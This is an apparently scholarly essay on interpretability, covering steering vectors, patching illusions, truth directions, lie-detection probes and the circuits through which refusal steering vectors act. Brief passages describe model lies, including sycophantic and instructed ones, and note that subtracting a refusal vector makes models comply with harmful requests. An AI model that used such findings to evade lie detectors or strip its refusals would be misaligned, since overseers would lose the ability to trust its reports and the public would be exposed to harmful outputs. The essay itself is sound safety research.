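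A single readout direction could explain much of why hundreds of orthogonal vectors can each make the model start writing code, so the model may not have a separate mechanism for each one. Suppose the gradient of the "write code" score is g = (1, 1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, and each raises the score by 1. In a larger space, n orthogonal vectors of equal length can all raise the score by the same amount, but the cosine between each of them and g can be at most 1/√n, or about 0.035 for 800 vectors. Vectors with such a small cosine have to be long to have much effect. In the experiment, the original vector worked at length 7, while the orthogonal ones worked at length 20 but not at length 7.

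If only the component along g mattered, the average of n such vectors would work as well as each of them, because it has the same component along g, though it is only 1/√n times as long. Averages apparently failed, so the nonlinearity of the layers probably matters too. The layers between 8 and 16 turn these very different changes at layer 8 into similar changes at layer 16, as the search required. Whether or not the nonlinearity matters, orthogonal vectors could trigger the same later circuit, so low cosines between steering vectors for refusal don't by themselves show that the vectors act through different circuits.

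### Structure that the model never uses

Steering at least shows that a direction can affect the output, but probes and principal components rely on activations alone, which contain much that later layers don't use.

Suppose an MLP approximates x² with ten ReLU neurons. Each neuron's activation is a bent line as a function of x, and the output is a weighted sum of the ten activations. In the ten-dimensional hidden space, only the direction defined by the output weights affects the output. The nine directions perpendicular to it are by-products of the computation. Methods that look only for patterns in the activations have no basis for picking out the direction that affects the output.

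A linear probe can find a direction that the model doesn't use. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x = 3 the hidden activation is (3, 0), and for x = −3 it is (0, 3). The output is the dot product with (1, 1), which is 3 in both cases. The dot product with (1, −1) is 3 in the first case and −3 in the second, so a linear probe along (1, −1) detects the sign of x perfectly, even though the output doesn't depend on that direction. If the inputs are spread evenly around zero, (1, −1) is also the direction of greatest variance, so principal component analysis would return it first.

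The output weights reveal the direction that matters in these examples, but they might not in a large MLP. An MLP with 40,000 neurons could compute 80,000 such functions if each used ten neurons and only a few functions were active at a time. The functions would share neurons, and each would leave its own by-products. Structure in the activations can also come from the data. If two input variables always lie on a certain curve, the activations will reflect that curve even if the network treats the variables as unrelated.

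Researchers can look for the directions that affect the output. In the two-neuron example, the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden activations is always (1, 1), so gradient analysis finds the right direction immediately. Researchers can also remove a candidate direction and see how the output changes. Critics of activation-based methods, some of whom would rather decompose the weights, accept this but point out that both techniques use information about the later layers, which the activations lack. So a direction found from activations alone may give some information about the mechanism that writes it, but it gives no evidence that any mechanism reads it.

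A decomposition that people can understand can still suggest the wrong circuit. Suppose a model represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. A method that looks for the sparsest description will find four features, one for each combination, because then only one is active at a time. Those features may be as good as two variables, colour and shape, for learning which objects the model represents, but they wrongly suggest that the later layers read each combination as a unit.

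### Patches that open an unused path

A direction can even pass an intervention test by combining a component the model never uses with one that normally doesn't vary. Makelov and colleagues showed how this happens when activation patching replaces only the activation's component along a single direction v with its value from another run.

Their toy network copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The hidden activation is (x, 0, x) and the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

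A run with x = 1 has hidden activation (1, 0, 1), and a run with x = 5 has hidden activation (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch has the same effect on the output without changing the third unit, which carries the signal. The first unit differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second unit, which affects the output.

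The null-space argument is exact for the hidden layer of an MLP in GPT-2 Small. The layer has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix maps their activations to 768 numbers, so for every input, there are at least 2,304 dimensions in which the activations can change without affecting the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John hands some milk to someone. The model should finish the sentence with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had traced the circuit for this task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction by gradient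 descent so that patching along it produces a chosen output. They trained one direction in that MLP and one in the residual stream after layer 8, then patched along each direction using activations from sentences with the names in the opposite order.

| Part patched | Fall in the model's preference for the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
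| MLP, learned direction without its ignored component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without the component that the main copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The preference is the difference between the two names' logits, and a fall of 100 percent means that on average the model no longer prefers either name. Patching along the learned direction in the MLP nearly halves the preference, but most of this effect disappears without the component that the output matrix ignores. The residual direction keeps most of its effect in the corresponding test. Patching the entire MLP slightly strengthens the preference for the right answer.

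The MLP may carry the signal along two directions whose effects normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They found similar directions for facts in GPT-2 XL, where a patch along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

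Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They test the toy network's third unit, (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is the correct direction, by removing the component that the output weights ignore. This leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test rejects the correct direction.

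This counterexample depends on scaling. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length one first, as the definition of a patch requires, gives an output of 5, and the third unit passes the test. But the illusory direction then passes too, because the network has only one output and both directions have the same readable part. The test can't separate them in the toy network under any scaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output matrix reads 768 dimensions.

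Wu and colleagues also consider an accuracy of 4.2 percent a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal, so halving the preference is a large effect for one component. The experiment on facts has a more serious weakness because each direction came from a single pair of facts and might not work for any other. Wu and colleagues regard the phenomenon as "a simple fact about the geometry of representations", and would treat well-supported cases as evidence of latent causal structure. But latent structure is different from the mechanism the network uses on ordinary inputs, and a successful patch doesn't distinguish between them.

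### The direction written and the direction read

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn this dispute into a measurement. They compare each learned direction with whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation at the same place and involves no learning. Let Δ be the difference between the two runs' activations and w the gradient of the output score. To first order, whole-state patching changes the score by w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length one changes it by

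(w·d)(d·Δ).

The first factor measures how strongly later layers read d, and the second measures how much the two runs differ along d. The two factors need not come from the same component of d.

For example, suppose that the runs differ by Δ = (1, 0) and later layers read along w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching changes the score by 1. Patching along either Δ or w also changes it by 1, so the test doesn't distinguish these two directions, even though they are 45 degrees apart. Patching along the direction midway between them changes the score by 1.21, more than whole-state patching does. If w were (0, 1) instead, later layers would read nothing that differs between the runs, and whole-state patching would have no effect. Patching along the direction midway between Δ and this new w would still change the score by 0.5, which Makelov and colleagues call an illusion.

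The angle between the two directions is large in real models. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in the last activation before the output, for tasks with two possible answers, in 13 models, and found a median of 79.7 degrees. A phrase like "the sentiment direction" could therefore refer to either of two nearly perpendicular vectors, one that reflects what the earlier layers wrote and one that the output depends on.

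In six small models, directions trained with the usual DAS objective had significantly larger effects than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places tested. At 4,300 places, the learned direction changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of replacing the whole input, but about one in ten exceeded 43 percent.

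Tanyel and Ayvaz patched activations at one verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B as it judged a film review. Patching the whole activation moved the answer by 9 percent of the full effect, while patching along a learned direction moved it by 86 percent. Nearly all of the extra effect disappeared when they held the later attention weights fixed. The learned direction had worked mainly by making later heads attend more to the verb. Tracing its effects would reveal a real path through the network, but one that contributes little when the model reads the review normally.

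Much of this problem comes from the training objective, which rewards a larger effect. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of whole-state patching, most of the excess disappeared. Differences in means, which don't use the output, also stayed close to the whole-state effect on most tasks. This is mildly reassuring for the refusal directions of Arditi and colleagues, which are differences in means. But these experiments tested patching, and the numbers may be different for steering or ablation.

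Whole-state patching shows whether the information at a given location normally reaches the output, but not which direction carries it. In the toy network, the illusory patch has exactly the same effect as whole-state patching, so comparing their effects would not expose the illusion. In GPT-2, the residual direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as faithful has a larger effect than the whole residual stream, so a larger effect doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. They accept this direction because the heads in layers 7 and 8 that signal the name's position write along it, and because it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects where the main copying heads, in later layers, attend. They knew which heads to check because other researchers had already found the circuit.

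## What computes a truth direction, and could something else compute the same one?

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer small enough that they could work out how it computes a truth direction. The model has one attention head, a normalisation step and no MLP. Each training example has four tokens: a subject x, an attribute y, a second subject x′ and a second attribute y′. Either both attributes are correct, as in "France Paris Italy Rome", or both are random, as in "France Tokyo Italy Cairo". The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it.

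Nobody tells the model which examples are true, but it can predict better if it works this out. After "France Paris Italy", a model that has memorised the capitals can be sure of "Rome". After "France Tokyo Italy", every attribute is about equally likely. A model that ignores the first pair has to give "Rome" the same probability in both cases. If a share ρ of the examples is true and there are many possible attributes, ignoring the first pair raises the average loss on y′ by

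H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The entropy of the truth label is 1 bit if half the examples are true, and 0.08 bits if 99 percent are. Ravfogel and colleagues use the term "truth co-occurrence hypothesis" for the assumption that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

### How true pairs cancel out

In the simplest version of the model, every token has its own coordinate and the head attends equally to all the tokens so far. The model learns only a value matrix, which determines what the head writes for each token it attends to. For a subject, the learned matrix subtracts the subject and adds to the score of its correct attribute. For an attribute, it adds the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts from the attribute's own score. If all these effects have strength 1, the head writes:

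- for France: −(France) + (score of Paris)
- for Paris: +(France) − (score of Paris)
- for Tokyo: +(Japan) − (score of Tokyo)

After "France Paris", everything cancels. After "France Tokyo", four terms remain, and each has size 1/2 because the head averages over two tokens. The residual stream also holds two entries of size 1, one for the current token and one that marks its position. (The matrix writes something for each position too, but at equal strengths those terms cancel here.)

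| Entry at the second token | "France Paris" | "France Tokyo" |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 1 | 1 |
| Position marker | 1 | 1 |
| France | 0 | −0.5 |
| Japan | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score of Paris | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score of Tokyo | 0 | −0.5 |
| Length of the whole vector | √2 ≈ 1.41 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Position marker after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Layer normalisation divides the vector by its length. The false vector is longer, so its position marker shrinks more. A linear probe on the position marker alone, with a threshold of 0.64, then separates every true pair from every false one.

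Without normalisation, no linear probe at this token can separate true pairs from false ones, whatever the strengths. The activation is then the sum of a part that depends only on the subject and a part that depends only on the attribute. Along any direction, the projections of "France Paris" and "Japan Tokyo" therefore have the same sum as those of "France Tokyo" and "Japan Paris". If both true pairs lie above a threshold, at least one false pair must too.

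This makes it hard to use the direction to find the mechanism that writes it. Averaged over many facts, the difference in means between true and false pairs points almost exactly along the position marker, but the attention head writes nothing along the position marker for either true or false pairs. A researcher who projected each component's output onto the truth direction would wrongly conclude that the head plays no part, when in fact it produces the whole difference by making false vectors longer.

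The same shrinking makes the model less confident after a false pair. With all strengths at 1 and the position terms left out, "Rome" scores 0.27 after "France Paris Italy", and every other attribute scores 0. After "France Tokyo Italy", "Rome" falls to 0.24 and ties with "Paris".

### Several routes to the same signal

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained versions in which every weight could change, with 512 subjects and 99 percent true examples. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly decodable only after about 7,500, and quite abruptly. At roughly the same time, the model stopped giving the memorised answer a high probability in false examples.

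The cancelling structure can form without the incentive from co-occurrence. With fixed, equal attention, it appears even if every training example is true, because of how normalisation shapes the gradients. If the attention weights can also change, a model trained only on true examples learns to attend only to the current token, and no truth direction appears. One false example in a thousand is enough for the direction to appear, though it takes longer.

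Different versions also compute the signal in different places. When the model can learn its token embeddings, a subject and its correct attribute end up roughly opposite each other along the main axis of variation, so averaging them cancels much of both. The embeddings then do part of what the value matrix did. With three layers, the route depends on the random initial weights. In four of five runs, the first attribute attends to its subject in layer 1, and the second subject copies the result in layer 2. The alternative is the single-layer route, in which the second subject attends directly to both earlier tokens.

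All of these follow the same coarse algorithm of looking up the correct attribute and comparing it with the stated one, but their components and connections differ. A successful truth probe at the second subject doesn't distinguish between the three-layer routes. A second probe at the first attribute can help, since the copying route, unlike the direct route, needs a truth signal there.

### Do language models do this?

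The hypothesis depends on false statements clustering in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this with 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event. About 2.1 percent of the events counted as certainly false. If these were scattered at random, both events in a pair would be false 0.044 percent of the time. In pairs from the same article, both were false 0.09 percent of the time.

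In this scheme, an event is labelled "certainly false" if the article presents it as not having happened, as in "the minister did not resign". An accurate article can contain many such events, so this result is not evidence that falsehoods cluster.

Small transformers with MLPs and up to nine layers went through the same two phases as the toy model when trained on English sentences paired by truth value. In pretrained Llama-3-8B, the correct ending of a statement was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering from false towards true at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences. Both results fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit almost any other mechanism that tracks whether the context is true.

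The most direct test of the mechanism was in Pythia-6.9B, where Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation between true and false. The signal built up gradually over many layers. It also improved during training while the model was still memorising facts. They present the toy mechanism as one route to a truth direction, and probably not the only one.

### Speakers, style and frequency

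*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group the writers of their training text into personas, some more truthful than others. A model could then infer what kind of writer produced a text and predict a continuation to match. A truth direction might also reflect a writing style common in reliable text, or how often a claim appears in the training data.

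These accounts make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms:

| What the direction tracks | Facts the model never learned | Negated statements | After a false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a stored fact | No signal | Reversed, unless a later step handles "not" | No change for a fact the model knows |
| Truthfulness of the speaker | Signal from the speaker's other statements | Depends on how the model recognises the speaker | Shift towards "false" on every topic |
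| Style | Signal if the style is typical of reliable text | No separation if the style is the same | Shift if the style changes |
| Frequency | Weak signal, or a wrong one for popular myths | Reversed if it tracks word pairs, weak if it tracks sentences | Shift only if the context makes the falsehood likelier |

The speaker account is compatible with the toy model. A model has to recognise unreliable speakers, and it could do this by comparing their claims with stored facts. Training would then produce a truth signal because the signal helps the model recognise those speakers, and the network would compute it through this comparison.

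Style can't be the whole explanation. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Germany" have the same style, yet probes separate sentences like these almost perfectly. The toy model contains no stylistic cues.

Frequency is harder to rule out, because in the toy model the correct attribute is by definition the one that usually follows the subject. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on statements altered with typos, negation, unusual word order or translation. They trained new probes on each altered dataset, so low scores can't result from probes failing to transfer. The probes separated true from false statements less well as the probability the model assigned to the wording fell. The decline also appeared on questions the model answered correctly in their original form.

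We would expect this if the direction tracked frequency. But a typo might also stop the model from retrieving the fact, leaving it nothing to compare the statement with. To separate the two explanations, one could check whether the model can still complete the fact correctly after the same alteration.

The evidence about false contexts is better. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, computed a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B from yes/no answers to general questions. They included examples where the user had declared an "opposite day", so that the direction would not simply track the expected answer. They then replayed conversations in which the model appeared to claim that it was conscious or had spiritual powers. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the projections onto this direction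 reversed, so that factual answers fell on the non-factual side. For general science questions, the projections barely changed.

Neither simple account predicts this. If the direction tracked whether the speaker is truthful, the representations of the science questions should have moved along it too. If it tracked only a match with facts stored in the weights, nothing should have moved. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, representations moved back and forth along the direction as Gemma switched sides. They moved much less after science-fiction stories. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role play but have not identified the mechanism. Another possibility is that the model compares each answer with claims from the conversation as well as with its stored facts, and sets aside claims it has marked as fiction.

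*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that moving a premise along the truth direction partly determined where a related later statement fell along that direction. So part of the mechanism that places a statement along the direction seems to use the position of an earlier statement. Context that should have been irrelevant also had a sizeable effect.

A speaker's beliefs may have a direction separate from the truth direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared falsehoods that people in a persona's historical era believed with falsehoods that they did not. The probe that separated the two was almost perpendicular to the truth probe. This is evidence that the truth direction does not represent what the current persona would endorse, although the paper warns that its truth probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

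### One dimension or two?

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained this with a two-dimensional truth subspace. One direction separates true from false in both kinds of sentence, and the other does too, but with the true and false sides swapped for negated sentences.

Suppose true and false affirmative statements differ by (g, p), where g is the component along the general direction and p the component along the one that depends on polarity. Negated statements then differ by (g, −p). A probe trained on affirmative statements points along (g, p), so it separates negated ones by

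(g, p)·(g, −p) = g² − p².

The probe works on negated statements if g is larger than p, fails if they are equal, and gets the answers backwards if p is larger.

All three cases occur in a single model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and the general one about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated. Consistent with this, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities labeled almost every negated statement incorrectly in layers 4 to 10, but classified both kinds well in the middle layers. The two-dimensional subspace seems to be a stage in the computation.

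A natural reading is that the early layers detect whether the city and country belong together, and that "not" takes effect later. A comparison with stored facts would produce this reversal, but so would familiar word pairs. The sentence is then true when "the country matches" and "the sentence is affirmative" are both true or both false. The agreement detector described earlier computes this function, and at least two different circuits can implement it. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found both inputs in Llama-2. One direction separated statements by whether they were true with any negation removed, and another by whether they contained a negation.

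The layer at which truth appears also rules out some mechanisms. Poulis and colleagues found that probes could recognise true city facts in early to middle layers, but correct arithmetic only much later. Statements that required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" before a list of five, also became recognisable late. When the list had only two cities, truth appeared early again, probably because the model could check two facts instead of counting. So whatever writes the truth of a simple fact at an early layer can't, on its own, write the truth of a sum. The mechanisms for facts and sums might still share a later comparison step.

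Other papers count the dimensions differently. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate probes for "is true" and "is false" and found that their directions were far from opposite. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and obtained an AUROC of 0.938 from a single axis and 0.989 from a full linear probe. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found several orthogonal directions that each steered the model's judgements of truth.

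None of these counts gives the number of mechanisms. A mechanism can write to several dimensions or share one with other mechanisms, and orthogonal steering vectors can act through a single readout.

### Do truth probes detect other kinds of falsehood?

If a single mechanism computed the truth direction, a probe trained on one kind of falsehood should work on the others. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.3-70B with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four but failed on sycophantic lies.

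They also failed when the user had asked the model to play a dishonest person. A true statement breaks that instruction, so the dataset counts it as the lie. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of only 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth, which suggests it had partly learned ordinary truth with the labels reversed.

A probe trained on one kind of falsehood may fail on another even if the model uses the same mechanism for both, because the probe can mix a general direction with features specific to the kind it was trained on. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them. The relationship between the kinds can also change as the model is trained. Probes trained on factual, logical and similar statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

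A low cosine between two truth probes is even weaker evidence. Suppose activations vary only along the first of two coordinates. Each example then gets the same score from the probe (1, 5) as from the probe (1, −5), although the cosine between them is −0.92. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each direction by how much the test activations vary along it. The weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in transfer, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The weighted cosine is equivalent to the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so its close link with transfer is not very surprising.

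Successful transfer can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to detect lies about geography, and the probe also detected lies about science perfectly. But every lying prompt began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions, so the probe may have learned to recognise the invitation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem using inserted responses that made no claim and so could not be lies. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received.

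Results are inconsistent across types of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that the standard detectors on an earlier benchmark often failed to generalize from one type to another, especially when nothing in the transcript revealed the lie. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites evidence that some forms of deception overlap heavily in a model's activations while others have different representations.

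The phrase "the honesty direction" is therefore risky. If a vector computed from instructions to lie reflects only the instruction, it will be of little use against a lie that nobody asked for. To check this, researchers need test cases that separate the instruction from the lie, such as true statements from a model that has been told to lie.

### A clean direction written by many rules

OthelloGPT shows that the mechanism behind a simple direction can be messy. The model is an eight-layer transformer that predicts which Othello moves are legal next from a list of previous moves. Linear probes can read the owner of each square from the model's activations, and moving the activations along the probe directions changes which moves the model treats as legal to match the altered board.

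A transformer can't easily track the board as a person would, by updating it after each move. If layer 5 finishes computing the board after move 20, only later layers can use that board at move 21, so the model would run out of layers after a few moves. The reason to doubt this algorithm therefore comes from the architecture, not from the direction alone.

Analysis of individual neurons in 2024 suggested that OthelloGPT computes the board state with a large collection of local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them. If a player has just taken square A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in layer 1 marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The model does not reuse this rule elsewhere on the board. An earlier neuron suppresses the layer 1 neuron when B4 is empty, but it still fires if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player,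 and later layers have to correct the mistake. The probe's reading for a square often rises and falls several times in the first few layers, as it would if many imperfect rules were adding and subtracting evidence. A more compact algorithm could still be running alongside the rules.

Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. They then removed the neurons that responded to one particular pattern of discs. When that pattern made a move to a square away from the centre legal, the removal cut the move's probability by more than 90 percent in 34 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent of cases when a different pattern made the move legal. So the neurons matter for the patterns they respond to, but other mechanisms often compensate when they are removed.

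The neurons that fit simple rules are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, which use the board to choose moves, so they are better evidence of how the model reads the board directions than of how it writes them. There is at least one competing proposal for how it writes them. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* argues that attention layers copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves. It takes this as mild evidence against the local-rule theory, but calls the proposed circuit a rough approximation.

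The board representation seems much more stable than the explanations of how models compute it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar board features. A model could produce those features by copying colours and applying local rules, in proportions that vary by square, and a probe for the finished board would give the same reading whatever the mix.

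## Do different steering vectors for refusal act through the same circuit?

The best circuit evidence for refusal concerns how later layers process the direction. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) computed three steering vectors for refusal at the same layer of the same model and traced the circuit through which each one acts.

Cheng and colleagues compared three steering vectors for refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests. The other two are trained by gradient descent, one to raise the probability of responses that show the desired behaviour and the other to favour such responses over contrasting ones. Adding any of the three makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. But the cosines between the vectors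 are only 0.10 to 0.42 (angles of 65 to 84 degrees). For Qwen 3 8B, Cheng and colleagues studied only the difference in means.

Such low cosine similarities don't rule out a shared circuit, as with the orthogonal vectors for writing code. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports low cosines even between vectors trained for the same task from different random seeds.

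### Patching a steered response

Activation patching usually compares two prompts that differ in a word or two and measures the effect on one predicted token. Steering changes a whole response without changing the prompt, so Cheng and colleagues compare two runs on identical text, one with the steering vector and one without.

Suppose the steered model answers a harmless question with "I cannot", while the unsteered model would begin with "Here". At the first position, the score is the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Here". The experimenters then add "I" to the text in both runs and score the next position the same way. They skip positions where both runs predict the same token and average the scores from the rest.

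Patching every connection separately would take too long, so they estimate each connection's importance. They multiply how much steering changes the output of the component at the start of the connection by how sensitive the score is, averaged over ten steering strengths, to the input of the component at the end.

A circuit consists of the connections with the highest estimates, minus any that aren't on a path from the steering layer to the output. To test it, the experimenters steer the model but hold every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. If the score is −4 without steering, 6 with full steering and 4.5 with only the circuit steered, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.5 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.85.

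Reaching a faithfulness of 0.85 required 8 to 11 percent of the connections after the steering layer: about 900 of 8,790 in Gemma, 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen. The remaining connections had a faithfulness near zero on their own.

### How similar are the three circuits?

Cheng and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the share of the smaller circuit's connections that also appear in the other. When they compared smaller circuits with larger ones, the overlap was consistently around 90 percent or more, whichever two vectors the circuits came from.

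This measure gives a high overlap more easily when the circuits differ in size. The smallest Gemma circuit in the comparison has about 300 connections and the largest about 1,200. If they share 270, the overlap is 270/300, or 90 percent, even though only 22 percent of the 1,230 different connections in the two circuits are shared. But circuits of equal size also overlapped heavily, and the measure is stricter for them. The 90 percent is also far above chance, because a random set of 1,200 connections would contain only about 14 percent of the smaller circuit.

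A swap test gives better evidence because it doesn't depend on how one counts shared connections. Cheng and colleagues steered with one vector while allowing only the circuit found for another vector to respond. Every combination of vector and circuit recovered most of the steering effect, while a random circuit twice as large recovered less than 10 percent.

The random circuit is a weak control, though. Almost any steering vector has to act through the later MLPs and the unembedding, so circuits for two unrelated concepts might also overlap a good deal. A better control would be a vector for an unrelated concept at the same layer, such as one that makes the model answer in French. If that vector's circuit shared 80 percent of its connections with the refusal circuit, then 90 percent overlap between the refusal vectors' circuits would be little evidence of a circuit specific to refusal. Cheng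 and colleagues report no such comparison.

The way importance is estimated also makes overlap more likely. Half of each estimate is how sensitive the score is to a component's input, which depends on the model's weights, the text and the tokens under comparison. The weights are the same for all three vectors and the text they produce is similar, so this half should be similar too, however different the vectors are.

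The three vectors are also not fully independent, because the training data for the two learned vectors included responses the model produced while steered with the difference-in-means vector. Training therefore pushed the learned vectors to reproduce some of that vector's effects on the output, but it did not push them to use the same circuit.

I still expect the main result to survive a better control, because the swap test measures function and the random circuit failed so badly. Different refusal vectors seem to act through largely the same reading mechanism within one model, at one layer.

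But all three vectors were tested in the same model, with the same fixed weights. The experiment therefore shows that one set of later layers responds to several vectors in much the same way, but it doesn't show that a refusal direction determines the structure of those layers.

### What steering changes in the later layers

Cheng and colleagues next steered the model with the difference-in-means vector and removed the effect of steering from one kind of component at a time. To remove it from the attention patterns, they ran the model without steering at each step of the response, stored how much each head attended to each position, and forced the steered run to use those numbers. The QK circuits then behaved as if nobody had steered the model. The researchers did the same for the values that the heads copy.

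They also tried two narrower removals, which subtract only the steering vector from the input to the values or to the MLPs and keep any changes that earlier components made in response to it. The table shows how many percentage points steering's success rate fell, averaged over harmless and harmful prompts. Before any removal, steering succeeded on 80 to 100 percent of the prompts.

| Steering effect removed from | Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Average |
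|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns (QK) | 4.5 | 13 | 9 | 8.83 |
| Values (OV) | 65.5 | 78 | 48.5 | 64 |
| Values, vector's direct effect only | 47.5 | 62 | 31.5 | 47 |
| MLP inputs, vector's direct effect only | 26 | 63 | 46.5 | 45.17 |

So steering works mainly by changing what the heads copy and what the MLPs compute, and hardly at all by changing where the heads attend. Cheng and colleagues also say that the vector's direct effect on the values matters more than its direct effect on the MLPs. This is true on average, but only because of Gemma. The two effects matter about equally in Llama, and the effect on the MLPs matters more in Qwen. The paper doesn't examine what the MLPs do with the vector.

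The circuits mostly fit the result about attention. In Gemma, of the 100 most important connections for the difference-in-means vector, 50 lead into MLPs, 34 into the unembedding, 16 into values, and none into queries or keys. In the complete Llama and Qwen circuits, however, more than a third of the connections lead into queries. Most of these have low importance, so the full circuits seem to include many connections that each contribute little.

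Attention patterns matter so little partly because the experimenters add the same vector, s, at every position. A head that gives 70 percent of its attention to one token and 30 percent to another picks up 0.7s + 0.3s = s. If the split changes to 20 and 80 percent, it still picks up s, though normalisation makes the amount vary a little. If only the first token carried s, the same change would cut the amount from 0.7s to 0.2s.

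Ordinary refusal may be more like the second case. If one phrase makes a request harmful, a head might have to attend to that phrase to carry the information to the end of the prompt. The frozen-attention test shows only that steering at every position can succeed without altering QK circuits, so they may still be important for ordinary refusal.

Because the head picks up s whatever it attends to, one can calculate what it adds to the residual stream without running the model on any text. Cheng and colleagues call this the steering value vector. For head h it is

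svv_h = (s ⊙ γ) W_OV,

where γ contains the fixed weights that the normalisation step applies to each entry of the activation, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and W_OV is the head's combined value and output matrix. The prompt affects only the length of the result.

The steering value vectors can be easier to interpret than the steering vector. When Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to one of the learned Gemma vectors, the top tokens had no obvious connection with refusal. One head in layer 16 transformed this vector into one whose top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety", and did something similar with the other two steering vectors. A head in layer 17 worked against the steering, since the harm-related tokens appeared only after the researchers reversed the sign of its output.

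Other heads responded differently to different vectors. One head in layer 25 mapped two of the steering vectors to harm-related tokens, but its top 100 tokens for the third included none. A list of shared connections doesn't show this difference, because the same connection can carry different content. The three vectors may therefore act through the same circuit in slightly different ways.

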